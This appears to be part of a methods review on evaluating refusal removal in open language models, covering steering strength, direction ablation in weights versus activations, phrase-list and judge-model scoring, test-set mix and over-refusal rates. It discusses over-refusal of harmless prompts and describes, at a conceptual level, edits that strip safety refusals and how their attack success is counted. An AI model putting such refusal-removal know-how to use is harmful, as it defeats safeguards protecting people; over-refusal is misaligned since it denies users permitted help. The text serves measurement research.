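A common check on a steering result is to repeat it with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does much less, the experimenter credits the effect to the chosen direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, object that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. For a small push, they approximate the KL divergence between the original and the steered model as

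KL ≈ ½ c² (vᵀFv)

where c is the coefficient, v the steering vector, and F a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to small movements in each direction. For example, suppose vᵀFv is 0.002 for one unit vector and 0.00002 for another. A coefficient of 10 then produces a divergence of 0.1 with the first vector and 0.001 with the second. The second vector would need a coefficient of 100 to disturb the predictions as much as the first.

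Luo and colleagues therefore adjust each vector's coefficient until the divergence on a set of neutral prompts falls between 0.09 and 0.11. The search doesn't use scores for the behaviour they want to change, so they can't tune the strength towards a good result by accident. Once the disturbance is equal, any remaining difference between vectors comes from how directly each one acts on the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' grammar experiment, described in the first section, also supported matching by KL divergence rather than by length.

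The matched value still needs a description because it depends on the neutral prompts and on the number of tokens, which Luo and colleagues fixed at 16. Young's limit was also 0.1 but covered only the first token, so an edit within it could be a much larger disturbance, or a smaller one, by Luo and colleagues' measure.

Matched controls can also give different results depending on how they are built. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with the user's mistakes, and none of 320 random vectors had as large an average effect. They then built another 320 from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it did. If a refusal paper mentions only "a random control", readers can't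 tell which kind it used.

### A re-test that had to search for the strength

Jacopin mainly discusses a case from outside refusal research that shows how an unreported steering strength hinders the next experimenter. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers suppressed the model's internal features for "rabbit" and the alternative "habit" and injected a feature for "green", repeating this at one token after another. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break before the second line. They concluded that the model had already chosen its rhyme at that point.

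According to Jacopin, the original gives no numerical strength for these interventions. It gives the probability of the new word with the intervention but not without it.

Jacopin re-tested the claim on four small open models and six publicly available sets of features, in seven combinations. Because no strength had been reported, Jacopin tried eight values from 0.5 to 100 at each token of prompts 20 to 32 tokens long, or 160 to 256 settings per combination. The best strength varied from 1 to 25, and in one combination the effect shrank steadily as the strength rose, so a single guess could have been adequate or badly wrong. In the two combinations with the largest effects, the strength of 10 from Jacopin's earlier work would have done nearly as well as the best value (a probability of 0.46 against 0.48 in one, and 0.78 against 0.85 in the other).

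The position mattered far more than the strength. On Gemma 2 2B, the same intervention at the same strength gave the injected word a probability of 0.46 at the last token of the prompt and about 0.00000005 at the line breaks. Jacopin found no sign in any combination that the line break carries a plan for the rhyme. This doesn't refute the original result. Jacopin calls the work a stress test because the models are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the features came from a different search method. A published strength wouldn't have transferred directly to other models either, for the reasons given above, but with it and the size of the activations, Jacopin could at least have worked out how strong the original intervention was.

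The missing baselines also made the results hard to interpret. In one combination, the intervention made the injected word about 34,000 times more likely, but its probability was still only 0.9%. The final probability alone can mislead too, because the word may have been likely without the intervention.

Residual refusal is hard to interpret when a paper leaves out the unedited model's refusal rate. In Young's study, one type of edit lowered refusal on the held-out prompts from 55.7% to 32.8% in Mistral-Small-2409 and from 83.2% to 33.5% in OLMo-2-32B. The final rates are nearly equal, but the edit removed 23 points of refusal in the first model and 50 in the second.

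One of Jacopin's results changed sign depending on how success was counted. In this test the model wrote a whole line after an intervention at the line break, and the line counted as a success if its last word belonged to the injected word's rhyme group. On Gemma 2 2B, successes rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 lines, a modest increase in the expected direction. But the intervention mostly made the model start its line with the injected word, such as "around". Some of those lines then ended in "around" or "found" and counted as successes, even though the model had only repeated or rhymed with a word the intervention had put there.

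With only the lines ending in the injected word removed, the count rose from 17 to 23, well within chance. Under stricter rules, which discard lines where the intervention had inserted the word, the count instead fell from 20 to 4 under one rule and to 0 under the two strictest. The intervention had removed the rhymes the model produced on its own. Jacopin had registered only the first rule in advance and describes the recount as exploratory, but the paper includes the counts under every rule, so readers can choose among them.

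### Layers, matrices and the moment of the edit

Ablation seems to need less description than steering, because in its basic form it has no coefficient. In practice, "we ablated the direction" can still mean several different operations. Suppose a model has ten layers, each of which writes one unit along the refusal direction r, and ignore for simplicity that later layers react to what earlier ones wrote. Without an edit, the stream ends with ten units along r. The table gives four things an experimenter might do:

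| Edit | Units along r at the end |
|---|---|
| Remove r from the weights of all ten layers | 0 |
| Remove half of r from the weights of all ten layers | 5 |
| Remove r from the weights of layer 5 only | 9 |
| Remove r from the activations after layer 5, at run time | 5 |

A report could describe either of the last two as "ablation at layer 5". The weight edit stops one layer from writing along r. The run-time edit removes everything that has built up along r by that point, including the contributions of layers 1 to 4, but later layers then write along r again. As explained in the first section, the two operations agree only when the weight edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream.

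Young cites earlier work in which later layers partly compensated for a removed component, so the effect of leaving some layers unedited is hard to predict. His own search let the edit strength vary by layer, with a peak at one depth and weaker edits further away. If a report gives a single strength for such an edit, that number could be the peak, the average or some other value.

A run-time edit can act on selected tokens, while a weight edit affects every token the model reads or writes. Joad and colleagues ablated at run time, at three points in every layer, but steered at a single layer. On Llama-3-8B, they also used different layers and token positions for the two operations, so "the refusal direction" was a different vector in the steering results than in the ablation results.

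Young's study includes one method that its developers published as a run-time edit but that he built into the weights. The method looks for the refusal direction in the part of the activations that later layers use. The developers reported that Qwen3.5-4B still refused 78% of harmful prompts after their edit, and Young measured 73.8% after his. The similar figures are weak evidence that the conversion made no difference, because the test prompts differed and Young also searched for the edit strength. He planned to test the run-time version but hadn't done so, and he labels his results as belonging to the weight version.

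### Restoring the length of the weights

Removing a direction from a matrix makes its rows shorter. Some tools then stretch each row back to its original length to keep the activations at the scale the model had in training, but this can bring back some of the direction that the edit removed.

Restoring the rows of an edited matrix to their original lengths can bring back part of the removed direction. In the first section's example, r was (0.6, 0.8), and removing r from the vector (5, 5) left (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If (5, 5) is treated as a matrix with one column and two rows, each row has length 5. Stretching the edited rows back to that length gives (5, −5), whose component along r is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −1, compared with 7 before the edit. In a real matrix, each row has thousands of entries and loses only a small part of its length, so the returning component should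 be much smaller. Its size still depends on the model, and a report that omits this step leaves out part of the edit.

Published results don't easily show how much restoring the row lengths affects the refusal rate. Young compared a plain edit with one that restores them, and the residual refusal of the two differed by 3 to 60 points across his ten models. But the second edit also removes the refusal direction's overlap with the average harmless activation, and each edit had its own search, so the 60 points are the combined effect of these differences. Still, both edits remove a single direction computed from the same prompts, and a brief methods section could easily describe them in the same words.

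### Allowing for output normalisation

The previous section described models that rescale the output of each attention or MLP block before adding it to the stream, which can put back part of a direction that the edit removed. To find out how much this matters, Young ran a control on all four of the larger models with this design. The corrected edit takes the rescaling into account, so that the component along the refusal direction disappears from what the stream receives and not just from what the matrix writes. These are the residual refusal rates on his 972 held-out prompts:

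| Model | Standard edit | Corrected edit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.2% | 41.0% | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.4% | 20.5% | −19.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 3.6% | 0.5% | −3.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 65.0% | 57.5% | −7.5 |

The correction lowered the rate on all four models, by 3 to 20 points. But each corrected edit came from a new search, and two searches can give different results by chance. Young treats a gap between two separately searched edits as clearly larger than that noise only when it exceeds 26 points, and none of the four changes does. The fall on all four models is still some evidence that the correction had an effect, because if it did nothing and rises and falls were equally likely, all four rates would fall only one time in 16.

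The largest drop in refusal, 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B, also came with the most damage to the model's other abilities. After the corrected edit, its scores on five capability benchmarks fell by an average of 21.4 points, with a 53-point loss on a code-writing test. The average loss on OLMo-2-32B was 8.1 points. Some of Gemma's drop in refusal may therefore reflect a general loss of ability, including the ability to recognise requests it would normally refuse.

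The correction also widened the gap between Gemma-2-27B and the newer Gemma-4-31B. With the standard edit, Gemma-4-31B refused about 5 points less, a difference Young did not find statistically significant. With the corrected edit, the gap was about 20 points. The comparison between older and newer OLMo models hardly changed, and the newer one remained far more resistant. Young didn't apply the correction to his other direction-based methods, so their refusal rates on these four models may still include some refusals that survive only because of the rescaling.

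## The same answers counted by phrase matching and by judge models

The same model, edit, prompts and answers can produce two different refusal rates, because the rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. These differences are the easiest to study, since anyone with the stored answers can score them again by another method.

### How four scorers label four answers

Phrase matching checks only for listed strings such as "I cannot", and a first-token score measures only how likely the model is to begin with a typical refusal word.

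A judge model reads the request as well as the answer. Some judges, such as WildGuard, are classifiers built for moderation, and others are general chat models that follow a written instruction. Human labellers also follow an instruction, and its wording can change which answers count as refusals. The judge in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) labels each answer as refusal, compliance or "unusable", and it counts any answer that only offers a safe alternative as a refusal. A narrower definition of refusal might exclude such answers.

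For a harmless example, imagine a model that its developer trained to refuse requests for cake recipes, and an experimenter who has tried several edits to remove that refusal. The edited models respond to a request for a recipe in four ways:

- Plain refusal: "I cannot help with cake recipes."
- Polite deflection: "Cake is mostly sugar. A fruit salad would be a kinder dessert."
- Late disclaimer: a complete 400-word recipe that ends "I cannot promise it will rise in every oven."
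- Repetitive nonsense: "Here is the cake the cake the cake", and so on up to the length limit.

| Answer | Phrase list, whole answer | Phrase list, first 100 tokens | First token | Judge model or human | Recipe supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal | no |
| Polite deflection | not refused | not refused | not refused | refusal | no |
| Late disclaimer | refusal | not refused | not refused | not refused | yes |
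| Repetitive nonsense | not refused | not refused | not refused | depends on the instruction | no |
| **Rate** | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% or 75% | 25% |

The phrase list applied to whole answers and a judge that counts nonsense as a non-refusal both give 50%, but they classify two of the four answers differently. Equal rates are therefore weak evidence that two scorers agree on individual answers.

### Phrase list and judge on 71,926 answers

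The largest comparison on edited models comes from Young, who applied a list of 33 phrases and the judge model WildGuard to the same stored answers from 74 models, ten of them unedited. The phrase list counted 43.3% of the 71,926 answers as refusals and WildGuard counted 35.0%, although Young had expected the phrase list to find fewer.

The phrase list and WildGuard disagreed on 17,808 answers, almost a quarter of the total. The phrase list alone counted 11,898 of these as refusals, and WildGuard alone counted the other 5,910. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, so the refusal rates differed by only 8.3 points.

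Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the scorers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at its own refusal rate. Young's scorers agreed on 75.2% of answers. By chance, both would label 0.433 × 0.350 = 15.2% of answers "refusal" and 0.567 × 0.650 = 36.9% "not refused", so pₑ is about 52%. Kappa is then (0.752 − 0.520) / 0.480 = 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

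| Models | Phrase list | WildGuard | Answers labelled differently | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 originals | 82.8% | 80.2% | 8.3% | 0.73 |
| 42 edited by Young | 39.9% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 0.39 |
| 8 edited by other people | 22.9% | 6.4% | 21.4% | 0.18 |
| all 74, including 14 further edits | 43.3% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 0.48 |

In Young's data, kappa fell from 0.73 on the original models to about 0.4 on the edited ones, while the share of answers with conflicting labels more than tripled, from 8.3% to 28.3%. The rise in conflicting labels shows that the fall in kappa isn't an artefact of high chance agreement, which can lower kappa when nearly all answers deserve the same label. In Bosco and Srinivasan's *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), for example, two people agreed on 85.2% of their judgements about whether answers were coherent, but kappa was only 0.24 because almost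 every answer was coherent.

The low kappa for other people's edits is partly such an artefact, but the two methods also disagree enough to change the conclusion. The phrase list counted about 1,780 of those answers as refusals, and WildGuard classified only about 310 of the same answers as refusals. The refusal rate after these edits is 23% by the phrase list and 6% by WildGuard.

### How much of the answer the scorer reads

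Most of the extra refusals counted by phrase matching come from phrases late in long answers. A compliant answer often runs to several hundred tokens, and each additional paragraph may include a warning or disclaimer that contains a listed phrase. If every 100 tokens had an independent 5% chance of containing one, phrase matching would wrongly count 5% of 100-token answers and 23% of 500-token answers as refusals.

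Young's results on his 42 edited models follow this pattern. The table gives the phrase-list rate minus the WildGuard rate, in points, for three lengths of text. He separated answers that ended on their own from those that ran into the 512-token limit:

| Text searched for phrases | All answers | Ended on their own | Cut off at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 100 tokens | +0.5 | −10.4 | +11.0 |
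| first 256 tokens | +3.8 | −5.6 | +13.0 |
| whole answer | +8.4 | −1.2 | +17.7 |

(WildGuard read the whole answer in the first and last rows and the first 256 tokens in the middle one.)

At 100 tokens, the length that the editing software uses during its search, the average difference between the two scorers was only +0.5 points, because a large undercount by the phrase list on answers that ended early nearly cancelled a large overcount on those that hit the limit. The two groups happened to be about the same size, and a set of models that wrote shorter answers would have given a different average. For individual models, the rates differed by 7.0 points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 25 of the 42 models, with the phrase list higher in 14 and lower in 11.

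To interpret a phrase count, readers therefore need to know both the maximum answer length and how much of the answer the scorer checked. If a report gives only "at most 512 tokens", they can't tell which row of the table applies.

### Refusals that contain no listed phrase

Phrase matching can also badly undercount refusals. Young cites an unreviewed report from the developers' forum of an editing tool, in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a judge model found more than 33 on the same comparison. The phrase count suggests that the edit nearly eliminated refusals, but the judge's count suggests that the model still refused about a third of the prompts.

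Two further measures separate these errors. Precision is the share of the phrase list's refusals that a reference scorer also calls refusals, and recall is the share of the reference scorer's refusals that the phrase list finds. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, who steered models towards refusal, checked their phrase list against an independent judge on 160 answers:

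| | Judge: refusal | Judge: not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list: refusal | 46 | 1 |
| Phrase list: not refused | 34 | 79 |

The phrase list flagged 47 answers as refusals, and the judge agreed on 46 of them, a precision of 97.9%. The list caught 46 of the 80 answers the judge counted as refusals, a recall of 57.5%. Most of the 34 it missed were soft refusals, which object to the request without using a stock phrase.

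The size of the error depends on how often the model refuses. If these error rates held everywhere, phrase matching would count refusals on about 52% of prompts for a model that refused 90%, and on about 7% for one that refused 10%. Khan and colleagues were looking for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 points, so they conclude that their reported coefficients are probably too high.

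Measured against WildGuard, Young's phrase list had a precision of about 62% and a recall of about 77% over all 74 models, almost the reverse of Khan and colleagues' pattern. The cause is uncertain because the two studies used different lists, judges and models. The patterns may differ because Young's edited models often comply and add a disclaimer, while models steered towards refusal tend to object in their own words. Experimenters can't assume that precision and recall from another study apply to their own.

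Scores based on the opening of an answer can also miss refusals. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) studied ablation after a model's last layer, where its effect on the next token can be calculated exactly. They tested a corrected version of the method on eight chat models with 240 HarmBench requests. On Gemma-2-9B, it removed the refusal from the start of the answers, but 116 of the 240 answers were deflections, which typically opened with a helpful-sounding phrase and then explained why the request was harmful. A first-token score would have recorded a nearly complete removal of refusal, although the attack success rate stayed near 14%.

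The gap is smaller for Llama-3.2-3B. After the corrected ablation, 19% of its answers opened with a refusal and the attack succeeded on 56.7% of requests, so at least 24% of the answers neither opened with a refusal nor gave harmful help.

An automated search that keeps whichever edit produces the fewest listed phrases can make this problem worse, because it will favour edits that make the model avoid those phrases, whether or not the model complies. Young's data suggest that the phrase count is still a useful guide, since across his 42 edited models the count on the development prompts correlated at 0.77 with judged refusal on the held-out prompts. It is much less reliable for choosing between two particular edits.

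### Broken and unfinished answers

Khan and colleagues also found that their phrase list became less reliable as steering got stronger. It agreed with the judge on 78.1% of answers overall, but on only 60% at a coefficient of 10 and 50% at 20, the strongest setting. Their sample contained equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals at each strength, so a scorer that labelled every answer "not refused" would also reach 50%. The phrase list came close to doing this because the strongly steered model often produced repetitive text with none of the listed phrases.

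Judge models can disagree almost completely about broken text, so using one does not guarantee a reliable count. Dang and Ngo ran two standard judges on answers from Gemma-2-9B after ordinary ablation, which had reduced half of the answers to repetition. The HarmBench classifier labeled 1.7% of the 120 broken answers harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labeled 98.3% of them harmful. The two judges agreed on the 120 fluent answers.

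This disagreement created an apparent effect of 46 points. By Llama Guard's labels, ordinary ablation succeeded on 64.8% of requests and the corrected version on 18.4%. When Dang and Ngo counted broken answers as failures, the rates became 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The result also weakens the safeguard in the 2024 single-direction paper, which relied on Llama Guard 2 to classify gibberish as safe. The next version of Llama Guard classified it as unsafe, at least on this model. Version 2 may behave differently, but a fall in both scores is no longer enough to show that the answers are coherent.

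Experimenters handle broken answers in at least three ways. Take 100 answers, of which 30 are refusals, 50 are full answers and 20 are nonsense:

| Treatment of nonsense | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| counts as not refused (the usual result of phrase matching) | 30.0% |
| left out of the total (Khan and colleagues) | 37.5% |
| counts as refused (the instruction in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*) | 50.0% |

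Excluding nonsense can remove a substantial share of the data. Khan and colleagues' filter removed about 24% of the rows at one layer. Even an empty answer can be classified in different ways. The editing software that Young used counts it as a refusal during the search, while his own evaluation, which uses the same 33 phrases, classes it as broken and not refused.

Detecting broken text also takes care. One of Young's rules, which flagged long runs of a repeated character, caught 162 answers, but a recheck cleared 119 of them, mostly coherent code with long hexadecimal constants or decorative lines. After these corrections, broken answers made up at most 0.6% for any original model or any of his 42 main edits, so how they are counted hardly affects his rates. Dang and Ngo's results were similar for most models, except Gemma-2-9B under ordinary ablation. A report should therefore give the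 share of broken answers even when it is tiny, because readers can't otherwise tell whether those answers affect the results.

Unfinished answers are much more common. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) counts an answer as a refusal if it scores below 0.4 on StrongREJECT, a scale for how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Unfinished answers score 0, to avoid inflating the success of the edit. WildGuard labelled 31.5% of the answers from Young's 42 edited models as refusals, and another 45% were non-refusals that reached the 512-token limit. Counting those as refusals too would raise the rate to about 77%. Nobody proposes scoring his data this way, and a reasoning model that runs out of space may not have started its answer, but the example shows how much an unstated rule about unfinished answers could change the refusal rate.

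### Refusal and harmful compliance

The StrongREJECT rule also combines whether the model declined with whether it gave harmful help. These questions are better kept separate, because a useless answer may neither decline nor give harmful help.

WildGuard's refusal rate for Young's larger edited models was 32.3%, so the edits succeeded on 67.7% of prompts if every non-refusal counts as a success. But the HarmBench classifier judged only 75.1% of the non-refused answers harmful, which means that only about 51% of all answers were both non-refusals and harmful by its standard. Counting every non-refusal therefore overstates success by about 17 points.

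The choice of measure can also change a comparison between models. Young tested whether refusal was harder to remove from newer models than from their predecessors. By refusal rate, one of the four methods worked better on the newer Qwen model, leaving it with 38.0% refusal against 42.7% for the older model. By harmful compliance, all four methods worked less well on the newer model.

An answer that a classifier labels harmful may still be wrong or useless. Young cites work by David and Gervais in which removing refusal raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Neither the refusal rate nor the rate of harmful compliance measures how capable the edited model is.

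Some papers use a different scorer for each measure. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares ways of training models to refuse. Its main results table gives attack success rates, judged by Llama Guard 3, beside refusal rates on harmless prompts, counted by phrase matching. The paper states this and explains it in an appendix. Comparisons within a column are reasonable if the scorer's errors are similar for every model. The trade-off between the columns is harder to interpret, because phrase matching may miss soft refusals of harmless prompts, while the attack success rates depend on a judge with different weaknesses.

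### Phrase lists, judges and human labels

Phrase matching has the advantage that its rule is fixed, takes almost no compute, and always gives the same text the same label, whereas a chat model used as a judge can vary between runs.

Evidence also supports using phrase matching on unmodified models. Young cites a study of six such models in which refusal rates from phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge differed by only 0.2 to 5.5 points, and his own kappa of 0.73 on unmodified models is respectable. Joad and colleagues compared phrase matching with human labels on answers to XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. Phrase matching matched the human labels on 90.0% of the answers (kappa 0.80), and WildGuard on 96.3% (0.93). However, they included only the 401 of 450 answers on which the human annotators agreed, which removes the most difficult cases.

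SORRY-Bench, another study that Young cites, reports much lower figures against human labels, with a kappa of 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judges that its researchers trained for the task. Both studies rank WildGuard above phrase matching.

Judge models have mostly been validated on answers that didn't come from edited models. Young says that nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on the output of edited models, and he made no human check himself, so his finding that the scorers diverge after editing doesn't establish which one is wrong. He also cites a hand audit in which a judge model counted too many refusals among answers wrapped in disclaimers. Judge models may therefore not always be more accurate than phrase lists, even on the answers that phrase lists handle worst.

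The second weakness is that judges can share errors. Young's two judge models, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, had a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models' answers, but high agreement doesn't show how often both judges were wrong. If two judges each mislabel 5% of answers independently, they will agree on 90.5% of answers and both be wrong on only 0.25%. If they mislabel the same 5%, they will agree on every answer and both be wrong on 5%.

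Judge models can also share training data with the models they score. WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer, and the training data for both OLMo models in Young's study included about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. Young repeated the OLMo comparison with Qwen3Guard as the judge. After direction-based edits, the newer model still refused more than the older one, by 32.3 points with Qwen3Guard and 36.9 with WildGuard.

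Human labels are the obvious reference, and several recent studies report how well people agree with each other and with automatic scorers:

| Study | Answers | Agreement between people | Automatic scorer against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* | 200, half from edited models | 195 of 200 | correlation about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, 0.75 for phrase matching |
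| *PsychoSafe* (2026) | 50 | kappa 0.85 | high |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) | 100 | kappa 1.00 | 95% agreement, kappa 0.86 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | 300, of which 97 for the judge | kappa 0.82 on refusal, 0.80 on compliance | kappa 0.90 for Llama Guard 3 on compliance |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | 320 in each Indian language | one reviewer per language | kappa 0.85 to 0.91, but 0.56 in Telugu |

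People usually agree about what counts as a refusal, and a good judge model agrees with them almost as often. The figures are not directly comparable, because the reviewers in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* marked the judge's existing labels as right or wrong, which probably produces more agreement than labelling from scratch. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, where agreement was low, so the result from a sample of 320 labels can depend on a few difficult requests.

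Agnihotri and colleagues come closest to providing the missing validation, because half of their answers came from edited models. They found that phrase matching overcounted refusals by flagging disclaimers, and that smaller judge models often missed indirect refusals. Their evidence is thin because the 200 answers came from only 10 prompts, and the correlations compare totals for each model instead of individual labels, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. They also do not report separate figures for the edited models.

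Young proposes that, for each pair of models compared, people label a random sample of 100 answers on which the scorers disagree and 50 on which they agree. The 100 labels would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points, and the other 50 would show whether the scorers make the same mistakes. Only Young can arrange this for his own study, because he kept the text of the answers private.

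## One edited model tested on different sets of prompts

Even with a trusted scorer, the refusal rate would depend on the prompts. Test sets differ in subject and wording, and the same edit can remove nearly all refusals in one set and fewer than half in another.

### Two test sets on the same subjects

Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, describe an edit of Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. They work for a security company, Cracken AI, and wanted the model to answer cybersecurity requests while still refusing other harmful ones. They tested the edited model on their own prompts and on a set they assembled from public benchmarks. Two subjects appear in both sets:

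| Subject | Own set, before | Own set, after | Public set, before | Public set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 7% | 88% | 51% |
| Misinformation | 100% | 88% | 98% | 74% |

The edited model refused 7% of cybersecurity requests on the company's set and 51% on the public one. By contrast, refusal of misinformation requests fell more on the public set (24 points) than on the company's (12 points). The choice of set also affects the claim that the edit is selective. After the edit, the refusal rate was higher for misinformation requests than for cybersecurity requests by 81 points on the company's set and by 23 on the public one.

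Hadetskyi and colleagues offer an explanation. They noticed that the edited model complied less readily the less a request resembled the contrast prompts. Their own test set was probably closer to the contrast prompts, because the same people prepared both for the same purpose. They don't say whether the two sets share any prompts.

It is also unclear how many prompts the 7% is based on. The company's set has 162 cybersecurity prompts, but 125 of the set's 306 prompts are harmless, and the paper doesn't break the harmless ones down by subject, so the number of harmful cybersecurity prompts could be anything from 37 to 162. Both rates come from phrase matching, whose errors may differ between the sets.

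### How the mix of prompts sets the headline number

When a test combines several sets, the overall rate also depends on how many prompts come from each. Young's comparison of older and newer models has a clear example. Of his 972 held-out harmful prompts, 772 came from four public benchmarks and 200 from his own collection of malicious-code requests. He edited Gemma-2-27B and the newer Gemma-4-31B with three methods that remove refusal directions. Averaged over the three, the newer model refused 49.3 points more of the malicious-code prompts than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the public ones. The overall difference is the average of these two numbers, weighted by the number of prompts:

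(200 × 49.3 + 772 × (−6.8)) / 972 = (9,860 − 5,250) / 972 ≈ +4.7 points

A reader who saw only the +4.7 would conclude that refusal was slightly harder to remove from the newer model. That conclusion depends on the decision to include 200 malicious-code prompts. If the differences within each set stayed the same, other numbers would have given other answers:

| Malicious-code prompts | Public prompts | Newer model minus older |
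|---|---|---|
| 0 | 772 | −6.8 |
| 100 | 772 | −0.4 |
| 200 (the actual test) | 772 | +4.7 |
| 400 | 772 | +12.3 |

The sign of the result changes when malicious-code prompts make up about 12% of the test. No particular share is correct, because nobody knows how often people would send an edited model each kind of request.

The 49.3-point difference also needs some caution. The average includes the failed edit of Gemma-4-31B, after which refusal was 90.1%, compared with 89.3% before. Without that method, the overall difference is −1.1 points instead of +4.7. Before editing, the newer Gemma model already refused 27.0 points more of the malicious-code prompts than the older one and 5.7 points fewer of the public ones. Editing therefore accounts for only about 22 of the 49.3 points and for almost none of the difference on the public sets.

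Young gives the same breakdown for all five pairs of models. The figures are the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in points, and those for edited models are averages over the direction-based methods:

| Pair | Unedited, public | Unedited, code | Edited, public | Edited, code | Edited, all 972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +5.3 | +43.2 | +11.0 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
| Gemma | −5.7 | +27.0 | −6.8 | +49.3 | +4.7 |
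| OLMo | −0.3 | +5.0 | +45.2 | +4.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small | +20.5 | +8.0 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Small Qwen models | +9.5 | +43.0 | +20.2 | +5.9 | +17.3 |

The OLMo pair is almost the reverse of the Gemma pair, with a large difference on the public prompts and a small one on the malicious-code prompts. But many of the edited models refused none of the malicious-code prompts, so a small difference in the "Edited, code" column may mean only that the edits had removed nearly all refusal of such requests from both models.

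### Refusals that are not about harm

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as a missing attachment or a question nobody could answer. Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety prompts and measured how much refusal remained for each type of request, with 47 prompts per type:

| Type of request | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four topics that content policies restrict (range) | 0–6% | 2–11% | 0–11% |
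| General safety prompts | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Safety prompts from a different dataset | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Treats the model as a human being | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Has no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Joad and colleagues give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the non-safety types, which fits the results for Gemma. But on the other two models, refusals of incomplete requests fell nearly as far as safety refusals. Llama also still refused 43% of the safety prompts from one dataset.

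The figures for Llama and Qwen are also harder to interpret, because the experimenters chose prompts that Gemma refused before ablation. Gemma's refusal rates therefore all started at 100%, but the other models' starting rates are unknown. Llama may refuse only 11% of the incomplete requests because ablation worked, or because it seldom refused them even before.

The paper doesn't identify the safety direction behind this table. It is unlikely to be the general safety direction from the main comparison, because that direction got Gemma to answer only 1.8% of the prompts it had refused. A direction described in an appendix, built from a filtered set of safety prompts, fits better. On Gemma it reversed 95.7% of refusals on safety and content-policy prompts, but only 25.0% of refusals on other types. Its overall success rate is 75.8% if every prompt counts equally and 60.4% if the two groups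 count equally. Joad and colleagues prefer 60.4% because about two thirds of their prompts are safety and content-policy prompts.

The main table also probably mislabels a result for Qwen-7B-Chat. It gives 87.1% for a direction mixed from all 11 kinds of refusal, but the appendix gives the same 87.1% for this safety-only direction and at most 63.8% for a mixed one. If the label is wrong, the table is weaker evidence that mixing the contrast prompts helps.

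A refusal rate meant to measure how much of the safety training an edit has removed should cover only harmful prompts. A model that declines to describe a picture it never received is behaving correctly, and counting such answers can make an edit look incomplete. Suppose a test has 80 harmful prompts and 20 of the other types, and the edited model refuses none of the harmful prompts but still refuses 45% of the others. The reported residual refusal rate would be 9%, even though no safety refusals remain. The other types are still worth measuring, with a separate rate, because they show whether an edit has also stopped the model from admitting what it can't do.

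### Over-refusal

A report also needs a separate rate, usually called over-refusal, for harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. The safe prompts in XSTest measure this with questions such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

A combined refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts can hide large differences in how models treat each kind. Young's full test set has 972 harmful and 350 harmless prompts. A model that refused 60% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones would have a combined refusal rate of 44%. A model that refused 45% of the harmful prompts and 42% of the harmless ones would have the same combined rate, but most users would find the second model much worse.

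Young reports the two rates separately. Over-refusal fell significantly in 41 of his 42 main edited models, with the exception of the failed Gemma edit. The edits therefore removed mistaken refusals along with intended ones, and an evaluation using only harmful prompts would have missed this.

Over-refusal results also depend on how the experimenter chose the harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues write that ablation drove over-refusal to near zero on all three models. But the test used harmless prompts that Gemma had answered before ablation, so Gemma's over-refusal rate started at zero and could not fall. A test of whether an edit reduces over-refusal has to include harmless prompts that the unedited model refuses.

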